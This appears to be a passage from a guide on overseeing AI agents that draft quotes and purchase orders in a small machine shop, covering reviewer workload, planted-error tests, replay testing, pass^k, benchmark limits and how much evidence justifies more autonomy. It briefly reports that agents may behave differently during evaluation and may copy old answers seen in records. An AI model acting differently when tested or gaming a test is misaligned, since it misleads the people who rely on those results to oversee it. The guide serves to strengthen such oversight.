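What the agent asks a person to approve also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual commands but 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors users caught. It is still a reason to ask the buyer to approve one complete order, with its purpose and delivery date, and to let the agent look up stock and prices without asking.

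### The reviewer's workload

Reviewing 100 drafts a day at two minutes each takes one person three hours and 20 minutes, which costs $133 at $40 an hour. If two of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, each error caught costs about $95. If the reviewer catches only 30%, each costs about $222.

The example shop has about 100 quotes and purchase orders a week. Reviewing 40 quotes at seven and a half minutes each and 60 orders at three minutes each takes eight hours a week, split between the estimator and the buyer. If the shop also required approval for every schedule change, delivery query and carrier booking, it could have close to 100 drafts a day to review.

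Growth could have the same effect. IBM's *From garage startup to AI-powered precision*, a customer story, describes Savage Precision Fabrication, a family-owned aerospace manufacturer that uses agents for draft quotes, planning and purchasing under human oversight. Its president expects the same staff to do four to ten times the work. If the example shop's purchase orders grew that much, checking them would take the buyer 12 to 30 hours a week instead of three. She would have to spend less time on each order or leave some unread.

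### Helping the reviewer find errors

According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when the AI's answer is easy to check compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it in other cases. A persuasive paragraph about why 6061 is the right alloy may therefore lead the approver to trust the agent too much. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) likewise warns that fluent explanations make a model's output seem more credible. The approval screen should instead show the source beside each entry, as the quote form does, including the supplier's own line next to the price. Correcting an entry should take no more clicks than approving it.

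The screen can also highlight differences from past cases. A buyer may not notice "300 m" on its own, but she is likely to notice it beside "last four orders: 90, 95, 85, 90 m". This comparison requires past records, which shops often lack for quotes. In a survey of 144 precision manufacturers for ProShop (2026), which sells software to machine shops, 79% priced jobs from memory. Such a shop can start by comparing purchase orders, since its ERP system already holds the old ones.

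For the most valuable quotes, the estimator could write down her own rough price before seeing the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. So an estimator who has forgotten an operation may also reject the agent's correct price. If the two prices differ widely, she should recheck the routing before choosing either.

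On other high-value drafts, the software can ask for a short reason, such as "checked bore tolerance and anodiser's date", and shouldn't accept a plain "OK". If every $60 order needs a reason too, people will soon paste the same one each time.

#### Measuring *d* with planted errors

A shop can measure *d* by planting errors. Software copies a correct draft, changes one detail, such as the unit or the revision, and puts the altered copy in the queue with the other drafts. If the buyer approves the copy, the gateway discards it, so nothing reaches a supplier. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

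Two planted errors a week would give 20 in ten weeks. If the buyer caught 14, the estimate of *d* would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. With *p* at 2% and a $5 review, the threshold would be between $284 and $547. That range is rough, but it is enough to decide that a review is justified for a $2,000 loss but not for a $75 one.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, or the test will measure the wrong skill. Staff should know about the test in advance, and the owner shouldn't use the results to discipline anybody. People who expect planted errors tend to look harder, so the test may overstate how well they usually catch errors, though the extra care is useful to the shop.

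Yu and colleagues suggest investigating long runs of approvals. If the buyer normally edits or rejects 15% of drafts, she has less than a 1% chance of approving the next 30 unchanged. Such a run means either the agent has improved or she has stopped checking the drafts, and whether she catches the planted errors can show which.

#### Deputies

Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers so that none handles too large a share of an agent's work. A small shop can do this and prepare for absences by having the deputy approve drafts one day a week. In ProShop's survey, 52% of shops said their working knowledge declines within a week of a key person leaving. A deputy who first sees the approval screen on the day the buyer falls ill will probably miss many errors. If neither the buyer nor the deputy is available, the draft should wait, and the software should never treat a missed deadline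 as approval.

### Whether to review only the exceptions

Some people argue that a person should see only unusual drafts. In *Earn autonomy with evidence*, GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, recommends that people move from approving each step to handling exceptions once an agent has met a set success rate. It warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence. Anthropic similarly argues that requiring approval for every action causes friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

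Suppose an office has 100 drafts a day, two of them wrong, and software flags 20 for review. How well the review works depends on how many of the wrong drafts are among those 20.

| What the reviewer sees | Time per day | Share of those errors caught | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 drafts, with full attention | 200 minutes | 70% | 1.4 |
| All 100 drafts, tired | 200 minutes | 30% | 0.6 |
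| 20 flagged drafts, containing 80% of the errors | 40 minutes | 70% | 1.12 |
| 20 flagged drafts, containing 25% of the errors | 40 minutes | 70% | 0.35 |

Exception-only review catches more errors than a tired full review if the flagged drafts contain more than 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%, of the errors. It never catches more than an attentive full review, but it may be cheaper. If some errors cost much more than others, the shop should measure the share of losses instead of the share of errors.

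Anthropic's experiment supports the argument for exceptions. The filter let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. Asking those testers to review everything the filter had passed would have added little protection. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the filter contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But the users had chosen their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

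A clearly dangerous command is also the kind of error filters are built to recognise. The anodiser's outdated lead time raised no flag because the date matched the ERP system, but a buyer who had spoken to the anodiser that week might have caught it. Liu and Du's sales system likewise missed some of the risky cases that no fixed rule covered.

The buyer in the example shop handles 12 orders a day and can probably read them all with reasonable attention, so she has less to gain from reviewing only the flagged ones than a firm with 100 orders a day. A busier office can review the flagged drafts and a few others chosen at random. Reading five of the 80 unflagged drafts would take ten minutes a day. If errors are nearly as common in those as in the flagged drafts, the flags are little better than chance and the office needs better rules for flagging.

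## Testing an agent before it handles live orders

The approval formula needs an estimate of *p*, the chance that a draft is wrong. A shop that has just bought an agent can get a first estimate by running the agent on old jobs, before any customer or supplier sees its drafts. The example here is the machine shop's quoting agent, and all the shop's figures are illustrative.

### Listing the ways a quote can fail

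Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard factory method for deciding which faults to deal with first. Many machine shops already use it on their machining, often because a customer in the car or aircraft industry asks for it. A few people who know the work write down the ways it can fail and score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability. A 10 for detectability means nobody is likely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough order of priority.

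| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Product | Cases to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the routing's 14 minutes when job cards show 20 | The job loses money | 6 | 7 | 8 | 336 | Jobs that ran well over the routing |
| Overlooks a bore marked ±0.01 mm | Price too low, parts scrapped | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 | Drawings with a single tight tolerance |
| Promises a date the anodiser can't meet | Rush fees or late delivery | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 | Jobs with outside finishing |
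| Writes 6061 for 6082 | Wrong metal, perhaps an unsafe part | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 | Rare or misspelt grades; emails that contradict the drawing |
| Uses a 14-month-old bar price | Thinner margin | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 | Jobs quoted just after a price rise |

Until the shop has run the test, it has to guess the frequency scores, and it should probably guess high for anything involving money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated customer-service requests, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model.

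Ranking failures by the product can also mislead, since the wrong alloy comes fourth in the table although it is the most severe failure. In 2019, the car industry's joint American and German handbook replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight. A small shop can simply test for every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however low the product is.

Some failures need an automatic check before any testing. If software compared the routing with recent job cards, the top row's detectability score might fall from 8 to 3, and the row's product from 336 to 126.

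### Building a replay test

The example shop receives about 2,000 requests for quotation a year. It might test the agent by replaying 40 of these picked at random, plus 20 chosen by risk, four for each row of the table. The random cases show how often the agent goes wrong in ordinary work, and the chosen ones show how it handles known dangers, so the shop should report the two sets separately. If the agent fails 2 of the 40 random cases (5%) and 6 of the 20 chosen ones (30%), the combined failure rate of 13% overstates failures in ordinary work and understates them in the risky cases.

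The agent should see only what the estimator could see when quoting the job. The easiest way is to restore an old backup of the ERP system as a test copy, switch off its outgoing email, and test the agent on requests that arrived in the weeks after the backup. The records the agent searches then won't include the finished job, its hours or its price.

The shop should write down its grading rule before the first run, because people who have paid for an agent may be tempted to excuse its near misses. The rule might require the material, quantity, revision and tight tolerances to match the customer's request exactly, the machine time to fall within 15% of the time on the job cards, and the promised date to be one the shop could have met. A case with the wrong alloy fails even if everything else is right.

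The rule should cover what the agent did in the ERP system as well as what it wrote. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 simulated office tasks and checked both. For the four systems examined this way, judging the replies alone would have overstated the success rate by about 11 percentage points. In one run, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed the checks, and the mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155. A shop can catch such errors by comparing the records in the test copy before and after each run.

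In some test cases, the right answer should be to hold the request, for example because the drawing is missing. But the shop also has to check that the agent finishes the work it is allowed to do, since an agent that never sends anything breaks no rules. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, systems given tasks with explicit prohibitions respected the prohibitions in 91% of runs but got the whole task right in only 67%.

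The shop should set aside a third of each kind of case, 20 in all, for the final test. Whoever sets up the agent will adjust its instructions after each failure on the other 40, so its score on those cases will rise partly because the instructions now fit them. If the agent passes 38 of those 40 cases and 15 of the 20 new ones, 75% is the better guide to its future work. Once someone changes the instructions to fix the five failures in the final test, the next test needs new cases, because the instructions have now been adjusted to these 20 as well.

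### How old records can mislead the test

#### Prices and costs

An old quote shows what the shop charged, which may differ from what the job should have cost. The estimator may have lowered the price for a regular customer or forgotten an operation, and an agent graded against that price gets credit for repeating the discount or the omission. Job cards are a better standard for machine time, but they exist only for jobs the shop won.

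That makes the comparison unfair to the staff. In the earlier underpricing example, 30 of the 35 jobs won had cost estimates 15% too low, and the other five had estimates 15% too high. If those were the estimator's figures, her estimates on the won jobs would average about 11% too low. An agent whose errors were just as large but unrelated to hers would average zero error on the same jobs, so it would look better than she does. That advantage would disappear once the agent's own prices decided which jobs the shop won. The shop should therefore compare the size of the errors and ignore their direction, which gives 15% for both.

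#### Answers the agent has already seen

Restoring a backup removes the answers only from the ERP system. The agent may still find the old quote further down the email thread or in a shared folder, or it may have kept notes from an earlier run. The answers could also be in the product itself if the vendor loaded the shop's history into it during installation.

The shop can read the log to see which files the agent opened. Any price that matches the old quote to the dollar is suspicious. The shop can also change the quantity in a few requests from 200 to 260. If the price doesn't change as it should, the agent is probably copying the old quote.

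#### Mistakes by the staff

Even published tests contain wrong answers. τ-bench, one of the best known, originally included 50 airline customer-service tasks. A later review found flawed answers or unclear instructions in 24 of them. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, on which the models' accuracy was much higher. A small firm's old quotes have probably been checked less than a published test's answers.

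If the staff got one quote in ten wrong, an agent that made no mistakes would match only 90% of the old quotes. The estimator should therefore work out the right answer for each case from the drawing and the job cards, without looking at the old quote or the agent's, and ask the owner about doubtful cases. The shop can then score both sets of quotes against these answers. If the staff got 6 of 60 wrong and the agent got 5 wrong, that is too small a difference to be a reason to prefer either. At 20 minutes a case, preparing answers for 60 cases takes 20 hours, or $800 at $40 an hour, and is probably the largest cost of the test.

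### Running each case several times

An agent can give different answers to the same request, so one successful test is weak evidence that it is reliable. If it succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on fewer than half of all their tasks, and on the retail tasks its pass^8 was below 25%. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. *T1-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, estimates pass^k from *n* runs, of which *r* succeeded, as

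pass^k = C(*r*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For an agent that gets a quote right in four runs out of five, pass^3 is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, while pass@3 is 100%, because any three of the runs include a success. A shop sends each quote only once, so a vendor that reports pass@3 is counting successes the shop would never have had.

In practice, runs are rarely independent. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system in Banerjee and colleagues' test, averaged 85.5% over three rounds. If the runs were independent and every task had that chance of success, pass^3 would be 63%. The measured figure was 78%, so many of the failures fell on the same tasks each time. The system passed exactly 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had different results in those rounds.

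Failures that recur on the same case are easier for a shop to manage than random ones. Suppose an agent is tested on ten cases, and it always gets nine right and fails on the tenth, a thin-walled housing. Its average is 90%, and the shop can send thin-walled housings to the estimator. An agent that fails 10% of the time on every case has the same average, but the shop can't predict from the type of part which quotes will be wrong. The shop could catch many of these errors by running the agent twice and holding any quote where the answers differ. That check would miss the first agent's errors, because that agent would give the same wrong answer both times.

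In the most thorough recent study of this, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran each task five times, using the airline tasks and a set of 165 general office and research tasks. They tested models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but an overall reliability score rose only slightly. That score combines consistency between runs, resistance to small changes, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Part of the consistency measure is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that is right four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, so a shop should always check accuracy alongside consistency.

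In their tests, answers varied between runs even with the models' randomness set to zero, so a vendor can't promise identical answers by lowering that setting. Most models handled tool timeouts and errors well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. A shop could run each case three times as the customer wrote it and twice with the email reworded. In recent models, stated confidence has come closer to the average success rate, but on the general tasks it has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A stated confidence of 95% is therefore a weak reason to skip a review.

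The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and stronger models have since appeared. Its methods are cheap to copy. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, each task cost about 3 cents in model fees with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 cents with Claude Opus 5. At those rates, 200 runs would cost between $6 and $69, though tasks that include drawings would probably cost more. Software can grade the entries that must match exactly, so the estimator need judge only the rest. If the agent gets the alloy wrong in one run out of five, the case counts as a failure.

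### What public test scores tell a buyer

Vendors often quote scores from public benchmarks, which are sets of tasks on which anyone can compare models. The benchmarks closest to quoting and order handling come from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and agents. One of them, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), includes tasks in configuring and pricing products. Leading agents at the time succeeded on about 58% of tasks when they got the whole request at once, and on about 35% when they had to ask the customer for details over several messages.

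In the newer test by Banerjee and colleagues, also at Salesforce, 16 systems each dealt with a simulated customer over several messages and succeeded on between 64% and 84% of tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing their scores doesn't measure progress. The scores help a buyer rule out weak models but are little help in choosing among the best, because the top eight systems were within three percentage points of one another and their order changed from subject to subject. Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first in customer support. The sales category had only 18 tasks, so one more success raises a system's score there by nearly six percentage points, and no category covered manufacturing.

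#### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, publishes the figures buyers are most likely to have seen in the news. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. On METR's chart as of May 2026, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above that length are unreliable. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's 80% horizon was about four hours.

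A time horizon of four hours doesn't show that an agent can safely do all of a shop's quoting, even though an estimator seldom spends that long on a quote. One of the researchers behind the measure warns against this inference in a note for METR (2026). Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, and METR doesn't have such a set. The published figures are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

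Time horizons also depend on the type of work. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cyber security, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen, partly because models saw poorly. Their vision may have improved since, but agents also need it to read drawings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Much of a shop's paperwork falls in that range, so knowing that a purchase order takes ten minutes to prepare does little to predict whether an agent will get it right.

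METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Naam, a critic of the charts, compares them with figures from inside AI companies and estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and research at an AI company may be harder than most office work. Part of the gap also arises because the company figures are based on times for experts who already know the job, while METR times people who are new to the task.

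*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where software can check the answer, but when they designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Quoting includes both kinds of work, since software can immediately check a material grade but not an estimate of machine time.

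Even a benchmark made of machine-shop quotes would not include the example shop's own records. Every agent would get a consistent set of files, while the shop's routings and job cards disagree. A score also depends on the instructions and tools used with the model, and the vendor's product will have different ones.

### What to ask the vendor for

A vendor may have tested its product far more than a small shop could. The owner should ask for evidence specific enough to check.

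| Ask for | A useful answer | An answer that shows little |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The requests, drawings and answer key, and how many came from machine shops | A public benchmark score for the underlying model |
| Error counts | "7 wrong quotes in 400, one with the wrong alloy", and the number of runs per case | "98% accurate" |
| Model version | The exact model in the test and in the product today | "Always the latest model" |
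| Reference customers | A shop with fewer than 100 staff and the same ERP system, using the agent for at least six months | A large manufacturer's logo |
| A trial | Permission to run the shop's own replay test before paying | A demonstration with the vendor's files |

If the model in the test differs from the one in the product, the error counts are for software the shop isn't buying. The owner should call the reference customer without the vendor on the line and ask how many drafts the staff still edit and how much the agent's worst mistake cost. A young vendor may have no customer of the right size. The shop can still consider that vendor, but it then has to rely more on its own test.

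#### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

Some vendors will answer questions about reliability with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 on how organisations should manage the AI they develop or use. *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide from the software vendor CyberSaint, says the standard has 38 controls and covers an organisation's management of AI, not the safety of any individual model. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, from DNV, which carries out these audits, also describes certifying a management system.

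An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined how the vendor manages AI risks. This helps a buyer who can't inspect the vendor's offices, but the certificate doesn't include an error rate for quotes. Machine shops know the same limit from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that an auditor found a working quality system, but a customer will still measure the first part. BSI, the British standards body, offers a separate technical assessment that provides evidence about a product (BSI, 2025).

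A vendor's certificate may not cover the tool it is selling. Aguardic, another software vendor, gives the example of MasterControl, which gained certification in July 2025 and six months later launched a tool "developed in alignment with" the standard. That phrase leaves unclear whether the certificate covers the tool. A buyer should ask for the certificate and check that its scope includes the quoting agent, that it is still valid, and that the auditor is accredited under ISO/IEC 42006. That 2025 standard sets rules for auditors and, according to the standards seller iTeh, covers how long an audit should take.

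## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

A replay test can show that an agent is worth trying on live work, but a shop needs more evidence before it lets the agent act without approval. How much more depends on how rare serious errors must be and how much one would cost. A firm that sends 40 quotes a week can seldom collect enough cases to show that serious errors are very rare, so it also has to limit the loss from each one. The example shop's figures are again illustrative.

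### Four autonomy stages

The example shop could use four autonomy stages. In the first two, the agent may not commit anything without approval.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | What moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Write drafts that staff don't use | A passed replay test and tested login limits | A serious error: back to replay tests |
| Draft with approval of every case | Write drafts for a named person to accept, edit or reject | 80 shadow cases with no serious error | Two serious errors in a month |
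| Commit below a limit | Commit small actions of one kind, all of which a person reads by the next working day | 59 approved cases of that kind with no serious error, and a tested cap on the loss | One serious error, or any change to the agent |
| Commit with sampled review | Commit the same actions, of which a person reads a random sample | Enough clean cases to show that reading every one costs more than it saves | One serious error, any change to the agent, or two weeks in which nobody reads the sample |

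Each kind of action moves through the stages separately. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a class of action, without using evidence from other classes. Three hundred good orders for standard bar would therefore not count as evidence for letting an agent send quotes. Jarmak also keeps some approvals permanently, which in the example shop would include those for new bank accounts and export licence decisions.

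*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agents can read files and edit the user's own working folders freely, but a person approves every job the agents submit. The developers would relax the approval requirement for a particular action, such as resubmitting a repaired job, only if they had evidence that the agent does it reliably without correction.

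Reducing an agent's autonomy should take less evidence than increasing it. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent gain authority over a task only when its results justify it and a person agrees, but lose that authority automatically when its results get worse. This makes sense for a small shop, where reducing autonomy unnecessarily means a few hours of reviewing, while reducing it too late could cost thousands of dollars.

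### What a shadow run adds

In a shadow run, software copies each incoming request to the agent while the estimator quotes the job as usual. She shouldn't see the agent's draft until she has sent her own quote, because it might influence her price. Software compares the two quotes, and wherever they differ, she works out which was right. At five minutes a quote, this takes three hours and 20 minutes a week, and the agent doesn't yet save her any time.

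A shadow run uses today's bar prices, half-updated records and whatever arrives in the inbox, which an old backup lacks. It may also show more accurately how the agent behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and live requests probably give fewer signs of a test than old ones.

Shadow runs work less well when one decision affects the next. Suppose the agent would have ordered bar on Monday, but the buyer waits until Thursday. Tuesday's stock figures then reflect her decision. The shop can judge each of the agent's decisions separately, but it can't see how a month of them would have affected the stock or the schedule. The agent also gets no answer if it asks a customer for a missing dimension.

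### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's quotes contain a serious error, and the errors are independent. The chance that *n* quotes in a row contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a *p* of 1%, this comes to 298.1, which rounds up to 299. An agent with a serious error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of producing 299 quotes without a serious error. If a shop sees no serious errors in 299 quotes, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

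If one serious error turns up, the shop needs the chance of seeing either none or one to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Claim about the rate of serious errors | Cases needed with no error | Weeks at 40 quotes a week | Cases needed with one error | Weeks at 40 quotes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 1.5 | 93 | 2.3 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 7.5 | 473 | 11.8 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 | 4,742 | 119 |

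A short run of good results is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, and finds that ten cases can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Even a few hundred cases can easily miss a rare error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test of 313 prompts would turn up no harmful answers 73% of the time.

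The test also fails many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 quotes without a serious error. The shop can allow one error by testing 473 quotes instead, but it should choose the length before the test starts. If it stops at 299 when there are no errors and continues to 473 when there is one, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

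Supporting several claims at once takes more cases for each claim. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among the claims. For the example shop to show with 95% confidence overall that all four of its agents have error rates below 1%, each agent would need 437 clean cases instead of 299. The paper leaves the tolerable error rate to whoever is responsible for the work, and in a small firm that decision belongs to the person who would bear the loss.

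### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every quote as an independent case. Suppose 300 quotes cover only 60 different parts, each quoted five times, and the agent always handles a given part the same way. The shop then has 60 independent cases and can rule out only error rates above 4.9%.

The mix of work also has to stay the same, because good quotes for brackets are weak evidence that the agent can quote thin-walled housings. The agent has to stay the same too, so the shop usually has to restart the count after changing the model or the instructions. If the shop fixes the cause of a serious error by changing the instructions, it needs 299 new clean cases, because the 473-case figure applies only to an unchanged agent.

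Finally, the error count includes only the errors somebody notices. If the estimator catches 70% of serious errors and finds none in 299 quotes, the shop can conclude only that the true rate is below about 1.4%. To show a rate below 1%, it would need 427 quotes in which she finds none. The shop should also count errors in the agent's draft before she corrects it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a record of approved cases measures the agent and the reviewer together, while the shop needs to know how the agent would do alone.

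Errors in estimated machine time take longer to find, because they show up only on the job cards for work the shop wins. If the shop wins 30% of its quotes, it finishes about 12 quoted jobs a week, so collecting 299 finished jobs takes 25 weeks. The 7.5-week figure applies only to errors a reviewer can see in the draft.

### Why a small firm has to cap the loss

Even a proven serious-error rate below 1% may not be good enough. The example shop sends about 2,000 quotes a year, so a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 20 serious errors, costing almost $40,000 at $2,000 each. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 75 weeks, and the vendor would probably change the model in that time, which would restart the count.

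The shop can limit the cost of an error much faster than it can prove that errors are rare. An afternoon of test orders can show that the gateway blocks every purchase above $500, and the block works no matter how often the agent is wrong. The shop can still lose money on a purchase below the limit, but it knows how large that loss can be. Even a few hundred cases without an error do not justify letting the agent make payments or send out drawings.

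### A worked decision on small repeat quotes

Suppose the estimator has approved 300 of the agent's quotes in a row without finding an error that would have cost money. The owner asks whether the agent may now send quotes under $2,000 for unchanged repeat parts without approval.

Ten of the shop's 40 weekly quotes are of this kind, so only 75 of the 300 are direct evidence. Seventy-five clean cases can rule out error rates above 3.9%. Checking these quotes takes three minutes each, or half an hour a week. At $40 an hour, the shop could save at most $20 a week by not checking them, or $1,000 over a 50-week year.

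The $2,000 limit protects the shop less than it seems to, because it applies to the price the agent writes. Suppose a customer reorders 200 parts priced at $25 each in small batches, and the agent uses the $9 price from a batch of 5,000. The quote comes to $1,800 instead of $5,000, so it falls under the limit. If the shop has to honour it, the $3,200 loss cancels more than three years of savings. To show that such errors happen less than once in that time, the shop would need about 4,800 clean repeat quotes, which would take more than nine years, so the answer to the owner's original question is no.

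The shop can change the terms so that an error costs less:

- Software calculates the expected price from the last order for the same part and a similar quantity, and applies the limit to that figure.
- It holds any quote more than 10% below the expected price, and any for which the last order is over a year old or the revision differs.
- The quote doesn't bind the shop until the estimator confirms the order.
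- The agent may send at most ten of these quotes a week.

If the last price was right, the most the shop can now lose on a $2,000 quote is about $200. In the worst plausible week, all ten quotes are 10% too low, the customers accept them all and the shop honours the prices, losing $2,000. Limiting each quote to $1,000 would halve that loss.

The owner could reasonably approve the $1,000 limit now, with the estimator reading every quote by the next working day. This saves the estimator no time, but customers who write outside office hours get a price immediately, and the shop keeps collecting evidence.

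Before it stops reading every quote, the shop needs to show that doing so no longer saves money. With a $1,000 limit, each check costs $2 and each error caught saves up to $100, so checking every quote is worthwhile only if the reviewer finds a costly error in more than 2% of them. To rule out an error rate that high, the shop needs 149 clean repeat quotes, which would take about seven more weeks. With a $2,000 limit, the threshold is 1% and the shop needs 299, which would take about 22 more weeks.

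After that, she might read two of the ten at random. That saves 24 minutes a week, or $800 a year, which is a modest return for the work of setting up the checks. Faster replies may be worth more. If the shop won one extra $1,500 job a month because of them, at a 10% profit, it would make another $1,800 a year.

### Faster ways to gather evidence

#### Replay tests

The shop has about 2,000 old requests from the past year, and an agent could work through 299 of them in a day or two. Working out the right answers, at 20 minutes each, would take about 100 hours and cost about $4,000. Running 60 cases five times each is cheaper and shows how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't produce 300 independent cases. Replaying old requests also can't show how an agent handles a new supplier, a new kind of fraud or a customer who replies with a question.

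#### Pooled results

Ten similar shops using the same agent would together produce 2,995 quotes in about 7.5 weeks instead of 75. But the pooled result would describe the average shop. If nine shops had no serious errors and the tenth had a rate of 1%, perhaps because its records were worse, the average would be 0.1%, well below the tenth shop's actual rate. The shops would also need the same model and instructions, similar parts and the same definition of a serious error.

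A vendor could collect these results more easily than its customers can, but it has a reason to leave out the bad ones. A shop should ask for each customer's results separately, including those of customers who stopped using the agent.

#### Separating easy cases from hard ones

A shop needs to test only the cases it can't show to be safe by other means. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary software. If a mathematical proof covers all but a share *w* of the cases, the number of tests needed falls to about *w* times the original number.

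Suppose fixed software sets the item, quantity, supplier and price on 90% of the example shop's purchase orders, so the agent can't make a serious error on them. Its overall serious error rate is then below 1% if its rate on the remaining 10% of orders is below 10%, which takes only 29 clean cases to show. But the shop places six of the remaining orders a week, so collecting 29 takes about five weeks, the same as collecting 299 from all 60 weekly orders. Separating the cases saves time mainly in replay tests, where the shop can choose which old orders to run.

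The overall figure is also consistent with errors in nearly one in ten of the hard orders. To show an error rate below 1% on the hard orders alone, a shop would need 299 of them, which would take almost a year to collect.

### Acceptance sampling and part approval

Manufacturers already use samples to decide whether to trust a batch of parts or a new process. In acceptance sampling, a buyer measures a random sample from a delivered batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number of parts are defective. Under a common plan for a batch of 1,000 parts, the buyer measures 80 and accepts up to two defective parts. A batch with 1% defective parts passes about 95% of the time. But passing doesn't show that the defect rate is below 1%, because two defective parts in 80 are consistent with a rate as high as 7.7%.

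Acceptance sampling works because the whole batch exists when the inspector takes the sample, and the customer can refuse the batch. An agent's future quotes don't exist yet, and next month's may be for different parts. A shop could create something like a batch by holding the agent's purchase orders until four o'clock, so that its buyer could read a sample before releasing the rest. But with only 12 orders a day, she would have to read nearly all of them to learn much.

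The car industry's production part approval process (PPAP) is a closer model for approving an agent. Before regular deliveries begin, the supplier makes a trial run, usually of at least 300 parts, on real production equipment. It sends the customer its measurements, a failure analysis and evidence that its gauges are accurate. If it later changes the material, tooling or process, it generally has to tell the customer and may need a new approval. A shop can likewise test an agent on real records, check how well its reviewers find errors and require a new approval after a change.

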